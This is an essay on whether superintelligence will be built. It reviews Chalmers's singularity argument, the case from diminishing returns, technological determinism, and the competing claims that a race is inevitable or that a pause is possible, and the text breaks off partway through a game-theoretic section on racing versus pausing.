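# Will superintelligence be built? The evidence from incentives, resources and development practices

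## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. People disagree about whether anyone can still choose not to build it. Those who expect it argue that competition makes it inevitable, because no company or state will stop while its rivals continue. Those who hope it is never built argue that a few companies and two countries do nearly all the work that could lead to it, and that they could choose to stop.

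Dario Amodei (2026) argues strongly for the first view in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models, describes the coming of very powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He argues that the recipe is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He adds that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, since nobody could enforce a promise to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the same reasoning in response to a public call for a ban. The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

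Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, thinks superintelligence is very close but rejects the idea that it is inevitable. He wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and called the industry's belief that it is a form of lazy thinking, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, had already proposed a way to prevent even human-level AI, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asked for an outright ban. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes inevitability as a narrative pushed by technology leaders who present themselves as the only people who can keep everyone else safe. He may be right about whom the narrative serves, but a self-serving prediction can still come true. Amodei, for one,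 has not used it only to excuse speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the whole industry to slow down, though not to halt, eight months after he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable.

### Superintelligence and AGI

Roussel and colleagues say that superintelligence has no agreed definition. Theirs is close to the one above but counts only "economically relevant" domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, meaning AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual work. The distinction matters for policy. Aguirre wants to stop development at AGI, while Miotti wants to stop it at superintelligence, and a person could consistently think that AGI is unavoidable but superintelligence is avoidable.

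In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He did not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. Amodei uses "powerful AI" for a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Those copies might well change the world as much as a single, far more intelligent system would, but their speed would not make them superintelligent by Chalmers's definition.

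Whether superintelligence will be built depends on how the word is defined, as one case shows. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. ETV Bharat reports that Elon Musk credited the proof to "super intelligence". President Trump uses the word even more loosely, for AI in general, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* mocks. If Musk and Trump are using the word correctly, people have already built superintelligence. By Chalmers's standard, Claude would have to be as far beyond the mathematician in intelligence as the mathematician is beyond a mouse, and one proof, however hard, is no evidence of that. The definition worth arguing about lies between these, and requires AI to surpass the best humans by a large margin in nearly every domain.

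### Can, by a date, ever

"Superintelligence is coming" may mean that someone can build it, that someone will eventually build it, or that someone will build it by a given date. Each of these claims implies those before it but not those after it. A proof that superintelligence is physically impossible would therefore refute all three, while a missed deadline would refute only the claim about that date.

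Predictions with dates make headlines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Chalmers collected some earlier predictions. The statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described how a machine better than humans at designing machines would design still better ones, expected such a machine by 2000. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that the resulting explosion of intelligence would come by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers himself said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its chance before 2100 at more than one half. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, which is a reason to distrust predicted dates but not to conclude that superintelligence will never come.

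A delay of any finite length can leave the claim that superintelligence will someday be built unconfirmed, but can't refute it. Suppose someone predicts superintelligence by the end of 2028. In 2027 the leading states agree to stop, and they keep the agreement for ten years. It then lapses, and a company builds superintelligence in 2039. The 2028 forecast was wrong, but anyone who said only that it would happen someday was right.

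Delay can still change the odds that superintelligence is never built, depending on what happens to the risk in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 2 percent chance that someone builds it. The chance that nobody has built it after a century is then 0.98 to the hundredth power, about 13 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the yearly chance instead halves every ten years, perhaps because inspection improves and refusal becomes a habit, the chance that nobody ever builds it levels off at about two in three. Preventing superintelligence permanently, rather than just delaying it, therefore requires a refusal that grows firmer over time.

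None of the three claims implies that superintelligence is inevitable, meaning that it will arrive whatever people choose. Someone can be very confident that superintelligence will arrive and still deny that it is inevitable, as Wang does, by holding that people could choose otherwise but probably won't.

### Capacity, motive and circumstance

Chalmers classifies the reasons why superintelligence might not be built. People who are able to do something, want to do it enough, and are in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Chalmers calls anything that keeps those able to create intelligent systems from doing so a defeater. A defeater is motivational if nobody wants to build the systems or someone actively prevents it, and situational if circumstances such as a war, a disaster or a shortage get in the way.

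A teenager has a driving licence and the keys to the car. If she stays at home because she does not want to go out, or because her parents forbid it, the defeater is motivational. If she stays at home because snow has closed the road, it is situational. If she had never learned to drive, there would be no defeater, because she would lack the capacity.

Chalmers left incapacity out of his definition of "defeater" so that his conclusion, that superintelligence will come if no defeater intervenes, is a claim someone could deny. If the word covered anything that stops superintelligence, the conclusion would be true by definition, and the same could be said of unicorns. He admitted that the distinction is unclear for someone who lacks resources, who may count as able but prevented by circumstances, or as never able. If training a superintelligence took more chips than the world's factories could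 make in a decade, either description would fit. The argument does not depend on which description is used, but it does matter whether more factories would end the shortage.

The word "motive" is harder to apply to a group than to one person. Chalmers's principle concerns someone who wants or does not want to do something, but a race has many participants. Each of them might prefer a world without superintelligence and still build it for fear that a rival will build it first. Their opposition to superintelligence is therefore a motivational defeater only when it changes what they do.

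### Who can start it and who can stop it

- Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time, start the training runs and can leave them unstarted. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, to the effect that a laboratory that wants to slow down needs nobody's approval. Amodei's answer is that a joint slowdown needs at least a waiver from competition law, since courts could otherwise treat it as collusion.
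- Investors pay for data centres before there is revenue to cover them. They can starve a developer that depends on outside money, and have less hold over one with large profits from other business.
- Chip makers choose whom to supply, within the limits that governments set.
- The US government can license, forbid or fund development at home, and can grant the waiver that Amodei wants. It also bars exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, which Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) counts as a big reason for the American lead.
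- The Chinese government regulates its own developers and is pushing for an AI industry that needs no foreign suppliers. It could order a halt at home. It could also, by refusing one, give the Americans their best reason to go on.
- Researchers can leave, refuse a task or warn the public. One resignation stops nothing directly, but when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, the heads of three rival companies were calling for a slowdown within weeks.
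- Voters start nothing and can stop a good deal, if they elect legislators who will write a ban. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the call for a ban, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable; Roussel and colleagues note that a Reuters/Ipsos poll bore this out.

Whether these are few enough to agree is in dispute. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, narrows the field further, to two American companies that dominate progress and two presidents, Trump and Xi Jinping, on whom any slowdown depends. Trump turned the idea down in September and Xi dismissed it as a Cold War playbook.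 By 20 November, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Trump was saying that the two of them had agreed on "joint guardrails", a phrase that commits neither to slowing down. Amodei (2026), by contrast, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Both descriptions can be true at different times, because few can lead today but more will be able to follow later. A joint refusal that needs only a few signatures now may therefore need many when it comes up for renewal.

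### How far AI has come by December 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is the clearest sign of how capable the best models are. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community ran the proof through several independent checking programs and certified it within a day. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for months, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

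The same generation of models makes mistakes that a child would notice. In Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Visual perception questions accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

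The test's designers used only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these scores are lower than a random sample of easy questions would give. Even so, they count against calling present models superintelligent, since "virtually all intellectual work" surely includes looking at a picture and counting. They are much weaker evidence about future models. Wang argues that AI research demands less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis did, so AI may soon automate it, and a model doesn't need to be good with coffee mugs to improve its successors. Amodei reports that AI's part in building the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026.

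### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical arguments are useful because they force anyone who rejects a conclusion to say which premise is false. But as Chalmers concedes, no argument from the nature of intelligence can rule out a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Game-theoretic models treat states or companies as players with known preferences, and show which gains and losses would make carrying on each player's best choice. The sizes of those gains and losses have to be estimated from other evidence. Experiments and simulation exercises put people or AI models through such choices under controlled conditions, but a volunteer with little at stake may not choose as a president would.

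Historical evidence, unlike theory, can refute the general rule that whatever is possible and profitable gets built. A single technology that people were able to build, had reason to build and gave up for good would be enough. We would still have to judge how closely superintelligence resembles that technology. Money, chips and electricity limit how fast development can go, so measuring them mostly helps estimate when superintelligence might be built. Observations of developers at work show whether AI is already speeding up its own improvement.

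Surveys, public statements and lobbying records are all evidence of motive, but lobbying records are stronger evidence than survey answers because lobbying costs money. Attempts to slow AI since 2023 are the closest thing to a direct test of whether refusing to build superintelligence is possible. There have been few, and a weak attempt's failure is little evidence that a strong one would fail. Forecasters turn all this evidence into a number. Many of their forecasts are conditional, meaning that they give a probability assuming, for example, that no war or ban interrupts research. Such forecasts are not evidence that research will continue uninterrupted.

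## Philosophical arguments that superintelligence will be built unless something prevents it

Chalmers turned Good's idea of machines that design still better machines into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. Someone will create AI before long, absent defeaters.
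2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will come before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose such long time limits so that doubts about particular forecasts would not affect the argument. The argument therefore supports the claim that superintelligence will come at some point, but gives almost no support to the prediction that it will come by 2030.

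### Why expect human-level AI

Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation, he argues, would be human-level AI.

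Some philosophers, including John Lucas and Roger Penrose, deny that any computer could do this because they hold that human thought goes beyond what an algorithm can do. Chalmers answers that if the brain relies on some non-algorithmic physical process, engineers could build machines that use the same process. Others, such as John Searle, hold that an emulation might behave like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, which is reasonable here, since a system that only behaved superintelligently would change the world just as much. He can't so easily dismiss the objection that a non-physical mind steers the brain. He finds little evidence for it but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

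Chalmers also argues from evolution. A process without foresight produced human intelligence, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. He gave this argument less weight in his 2012 reply to commentaries on his paper. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck. Even then, anyone able to ask about it would live on a planet where it had evolved, so we can infer little from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

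### Is human-level AI too hard to compute?

In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues published a mathematical argument that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI. A reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), sets out their theorem and disputes the conclusion they draw from it.

The theorem concerns a learner that receives examples of situations paired with behaviours. From these, it must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a fitting behaviour more often than random guessing would. If five of 100 possible behaviours fit, the program must succeed more than 5 percent of the time. The margin over guessing can be small and can shrink as the problem grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of the problem's size. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this task is intractable, meaning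 that the computation it needs soon becomes unmanageable as the problem grows. Their proof shows that a fast method for it would also solve another problem already known to be intractable.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about where the examples come from. As stated, the problem allows them to come from any distribution, including one as patternless to the learner as encrypted text. The fact that no method can learn every distribution does not show that no method can learn human behaviour. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and children learn a good deal of it.

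No result of 2026 refutes the theorem, because it concerns how the difficulty grows with size, which a finite number of successes can't settle. But if human behaviour were as hard to learn as the theorem's worst cases, models trained on human text would do hardly better than chance. The best ones answer at least 96 percent of Google's easy questions correctly on a single try, and Claude helped Alpöge find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026. The practical conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues drew now looks wrong, even if their theorem is right. The theorem also covers only learning from examples, so it doesn't apply to brain emulation.

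Selmer Bringsjord, one of the 26 commentators, offered another argument from the theory of computation. He argued that a machine limited to what an ordinary computer can compute can never create one that exceeds this limit, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that a great range of intelligence fits below the limit. Mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within that range, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of it.

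### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The step from AI to AI+ depends on the method used to create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation on its own, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. In 2010 Chalmers had to leave open which method would succeed, but frontier developers have since got most of their results from machine learning, which strengthens this step of the argument.

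Someone could still deny that superintelligence is possible by claiming that humans are already at or near the upper limit of intelligence, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just at the maximum. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Chalmers says that all human minds so far, about a hundred billion, occupy "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. This is a claim about the size of the space, and it doesn't show that anyone can reach the rest of it.

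The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

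Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three classes. Structural obstacles mean that no self-amplifying ability exists. Correlation obstacles mean that one exists, but the abilities people care about do not grow with it. Manifestation obstacles, which include his defeaters, mean that the abilities exist but nobody uses them. Structural obstacles include an upper limit on intelligence and a failure of takeoff, in which higher intelligence is possible but humans are not clever enough to create it. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious structural obstacle, and in 2012 he was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

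A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed why the thesis matters by pointing out that Good's reasoning seems to apply to teaching as well. A superteacher could teach people to be even better teachers, who would teach still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would leave today's education far behind. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 percent better than another does not turn out pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and pupils' brains limit how good they can become in any case. Chalmers thinks AI design may differ in these respects, but the form of Good's argument can't establish that it does.

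### Diminishing returns

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the proportionality thesis the scrutiny Chalmers wanted. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the doubling continued only because of enormous increases in money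 and labour.

Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If a tenth of the process can't go any faster, the whole can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest speeds up. Factories, mines and power stations are likely bottlenecks. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement.

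Chalmers's own evidence for proportionality is weaker. He wrote that a small difference in design ability among humans, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad raises two objections, and both seem right. The first is that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The second is that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability in the way that Chalmers needs.

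How much of the conclusion do they remove? Thorstad discusses a formula from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that helps to answer this. It sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to the design effort applied, divided by the difficulty of further improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance:

rate of growth of intelligence = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose that AI does the designing, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the formula gives infinite intelligence after a finite time. Bostrom argued for falling recalcitrance by assuming that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad shows that the effort grew enormously.

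But under the same formula, superintelligence would stay out of reach for good only if intelligence had an upper limit or recalcitrance became infinite at some finite level. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If it rises with the square of intelligence, growth follows the square root of time, which is slow but passes any level if the effort goes on long enough. Thorstad acknowledges that his reasons do not make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. He also calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That is too slow to be called an explosion, but it would still end in superintelligence.

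Thorstad's objection therefore weakens predictions of superintelligence by a given date much more than the prediction that it will come eventually. The pace also depends on how much research effort AI itself adds. Thorstad correctly replies that ideas run out because of the problem itself, regardless of who works on it. But copies of an AI researcher can multiply faster than human researchers can. Whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas should be measured in AI research itself, where the returns may differ from those in medicine or chip making.

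If the proportionality thesis fails, Chalmers has a fallback argument, in which AI+ systems can't become much more intelligent but can run very fast and in great numbers. He wrote in 2012 that a system that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be far beyond us, at least as far as humans are beyond dogs, if not as far as humans are beyond mice. This abandons his earlier rule that speed alone does not count as intelligence, but it shows that a world without superintelligence in his sense could be nearly as strange as one with it.

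The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, found Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is already rising and would reach the required level without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that average scores on intelligence tests rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but not people as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He conceded that cultural and economic growth may be stronger, but saw little reason to expect them to produce such a gap within centuries. More capable people would in any case not be AI, so Hanson's trend is weak evidence on whether anyone will build superintelligence.

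### Abilities that don't grow together

Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is one measurable thing, which is an obvious point to dispute. His version requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If better programmers write AI systems that program better still, programming ability grows explosively. Whether scientific judgement or the ability to make peace grows with it depends on how closely they are linked to programming.

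There is more evidence for this obstacle in 2026 than there was in 2010. Models that help with proofs at the frontier of mathematics still miscount coffee mugs in a picture, so some abilities have advanced much faster than others. Chalmers's answer is that one ability can lead to another indirectly. For example, a system that programs well but interprets pictures poorly could build another system that interprets them well. This is plausible for any task where a developer can tell success from failure, such as counting mugs. It is less plausible for political wisdom, because people disagree about what success would be and may wait decades to find out whether it was achieved. If superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all intellectual work, a few abilities that are hard to develop could delay it until well after AI had surpassed people at research.

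### Defeaters

The remaining obstacles would stop people or machines from using an ability they already have. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, and that this one could too. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which could also find new sources. He adds that active prevention could use legal, financial or military means.

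Chalmers thought motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he found it "far from obvious" that there would be any defeaters at all. He also doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely, and a footnote gives one reason. In a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, someone asked whether the government might try to prevent AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people saw the consequences. This was a conversation after a talk, not a survey of military opinion, but Amodei and others give the same reasoning today.

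The decision to build superintelligence may fall to AI+ systems rather than humans. These systems might decline to build more intelligent successors, either because people design them that way or because they see that such successors would not serve their interests. They might also stop others from building one. Chalmers grants that a single AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent systems would be enough to overcome this reluctance, provided it comes first. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to control it. Nobody knows what AI+ systems would want, so this possibility is weak evidence either way.

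After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected to the phrase "absent defeaters". In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that without an analysis of the defeaters, the argument amounts to saying that something is true unless something proves it false. Chalmers largely answers this complaint in the published paper, which classifies the defeaters and does not count incapacity as one. His conclusion would therefore be false if people remained free and willing to build superintelligence and had enough resources for centuries, but still failed. A defender could still make the conclusion unfalsifiable by calling every incapacity a shortage of resources.

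In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2012) objects that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". If superintelligence is likely, Prinz reasons, then it has probably arisen already, and superintelligent beings have probably created many simulated worlds. Simulated people would then outnumber all others, and we are probably among them. Our creators would destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, much as scientists leave a program running overnight, and would have little to fear from what happened inside. Even if Prinz is right, destruction by our creators would be a catastrophe, which is one kind of defeater. Like his more ordinary worries about disease and weapons, his argument gives a reason to expect defeaters, but it doesn't refute the conclusion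 that superintelligence will be built if there are none.

### Whatever is possible gets built

Chalmers argues from the nature of intelligence, while other writers reach a similar conclusion from the nature of technology in general. The most careful version of the argument from technology is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds, roughly, that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

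The idea is that neglecting a technology only delays it. If nobody funds a line of research, progress elsewhere still brings better instruments and understanding, until work that once required a huge programme takes very little effort. Funding choices affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually do. Bostrom notes that this is not a tautology. It would be false if some possible technology were so difficult that endless effort never achieved it, or if some capability depended on a technology that people could develop but never did, even though science in general continued to advance.

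Opponents of superintelligence hope for that last exception. They want one technology to stay undeveloped while the rest of science continues, so citing the conjecture against them assumes that they will fail. The mechanism behind the conjecture still gives them reason to worry, because a ban on superintelligence becomes harder to enforce if ordinary progress in chips and algorithms makes it cheaper to build every year. The ban may therefore have to extend to the research that leads up to superintelligence.

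The conjecture is also about capabilities, not particular machines. It would hold whether a capability such as curing most diseases came from superintelligence or from many narrower AI systems and a century of medicine. Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it, so people could know how to build a superintelligence and not build one.

### Technological determinism

Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* describes determinism as the claims that technology develops along a predictable path that culture and politics can't alter, and that it then shapes society. Only the first claim bears on whether superintelligence will be built, and one could accept it while thinking that societies use the same inventions very differently.

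Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a strong version of this argument. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way. They write about AI that replaces human workers altogether, which need not be superintelligent, but their reasoning would also apply to superintelligence. They have an interest in the conclusion, because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

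Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that different people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs, he found irrigation, monumental buildings, currency and tax officials in a society that had developed separately from his own for more than ten thousand years. They also estimate that the computing power needed for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

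These cases show that inventions rarely depend on one person. If Bell had given up, we would still have telephones. But both Bell and Gray wanted to build a telephone, and nobody was trying to stop them. Double inventions are evidence of what happens when one inventor drops out, but very weak evidence of what happens when all of them refuse or a government forbids the work. A list of inventions is also a skewed sample, because it leaves out technologies that people were able to build but all declined to.

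Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have restrained some technologies, and they explain this by the availability of substitutes. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job, but they have found it much harder to give up nuclear weapons, which nothing else replaces. If they are right, people who want to stop at AGI have some reason for hope, because an AI about as capable as a skilled human in every job would offer much of what people want from superintelligence. It would be a good substitute in medicine or office work, but a poor one in a war against an opponent who had superintelligence. The case for inevitability is therefore much stronger when rivals fear one another than when companies only want to make money.

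In *Technocalvinism*, an essay published by the Cosmos Institute, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago calls this sort of determinism closer to a faith than to a law. He accepts that technological forces are powerful but argues that people have steered them before. He wants developers to build the AI equivalent of renewable energy, meaning AI that transforms the economy and still leaves humans in charge of it. Such an alternative would be the kind of substitute that makes restraint possible. Dotson (2015) draws attention to the social processes that lead people to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable. People who are convinced that resistance is useless don't resist, so the prediction can come true partly because they believed it.

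### From "someone could" to "someone will"

If superintelligence can be built, whether anyone builds it depends on how many developers have the capacity, how long they keep wanting to, and whether anyone stops them.

If developers decide independently, the chance that at least one will build superintelligence rises quickly with the number of developers able to do so. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per year of going ahead. With two developers, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 18 percent. With fifty, it is more than 99 percent. But developers do not decide independently. A treaty or a frightening accident could hold back all fifty at once, and in a race, one developer's start can lead all the others to start too. Researchers use formal models of races to try to work out which of these will happen.

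For superintelligence to be built, developers must also keep wanting to build it. They could lose that wish if weaker AI gave them most of what they wanted, or if they came to believe that they could not control a superintelligence. Their motive depends on what they believe about the danger, so a developer who is wrongly confident of staying in control has as strong a motive as one who is right. Prevention has to last even longer, because it fails if anyone succeeds in building superintelligence in any year.

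Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues that these conditions plainly do not hold. He grants that almost anything may happen over a million years, and that thermodynamics makes human extinction inevitable in the very long run. But he says this is no reason to build superintelligence today, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die today. He proposes the term "10-inevitable" for something inevitable within ten years, and argues that superintelligence is not inevitable on any such timescale. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. By his count, only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward, and the few people able to do the work move between the same employers.

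He also answers the usual arguments that those few will continue. Some argue that superintelligence is too valuable to leave alone. He replies that the gains would go to the machines and not to us, and that modern societies already forgo many valuable things, such as nuclear power, out of caution. Others argue that China will build it if America doesn't. He replies that the Chinese can understand the danger as well as Americans can and have no more wish to die. Others say that history is heading towards superintelligence. He replies that the same trends could just as well lead to other futures, such as one in which people upload their minds to computers.

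Borretti's argument succeeds against the strict claim that superintelligence will arrive whatever people choose, since that claim is false if two companies could prevent it by stopping. But having few builders doesn't make building unlikely. A town with only one baker will almost certainly have bread tomorrow, even though the baker could decide not to bake. When there are fewer builders, fewer people would have to change their minds, but they may still not do so. The companies at the frontier are especially unlikely to, because they got there partly by wanting to build very powerful AI more than others did.

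His comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar weakness. He points out that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all once wanted the bomb and never got it, though proliferation must have looked much more inevitable then than superintelligence does now. But they gave up a weapon that other countries already had. With superintelligence, the first one may be the one that matters, and preventing it is a different task from limiting the spread. His reply about China is stronger, though it requires both governments to see the same danger and each to believe that the other sees it. Those beliefs are held by particular people and can change with an election or a single intelligence report.

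### Where the burden of proof lies

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are subjective, philosophical disagreements about technological change more than objective, material ones. That fits the dispute over whether history has a direction, but it fits the dispute over diminishing returns much less well, because people can measure whether AI research is getting harder more quickly than AI is getting better at doing it.

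Philosophical argument can help establish who has to explain what. Human brains exist and are physical systems, so anyone who says that human-level AI is impossible has to explain what brains have that machines can't. But anyone who claims that AI will rapidly become vastly more intelligent than people has to justify that claim. Thorstad is right that it is an extraordinary claim, and one example about Turing isn't enough to support it. According to Chalmers, opponents of his conclusion must name the defeater, or obstacle, they expect, and anyone who drops the words "absent defeaters" must show that none will arise.

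These arguments don't give a probability that superintelligence will be built. Suppose someone gives each of Chalmers's three steps a 90 percent chance of being correct, given the steps before it. The chance that all three are correct is then about 73 percent. The chance that superintelligence arrives by this route is 69 percent if they put the chance of no defeater at 95 percent, and 36 percent if they put it at 50 percent. The difference comes entirely from what people will want and what will happen to them, and we can infer almost nothing about either from the nature of intelligence.

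## Game-theoretic models of racing and pausing

What a government does about superintelligence depends partly on what it expects other governments to do. Game theorists model such decisions by assigning each player a payoff for every combination of choices. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An outcome can be stable even if every player dislikes it, and people who call the race to superintelligence inescapable usually have this kind of outcome in mind.

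### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose that two states can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In each cell below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. Only the order of the numbers matters. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused.

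Now suppose that racing alone is worth less than a mutual pause, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

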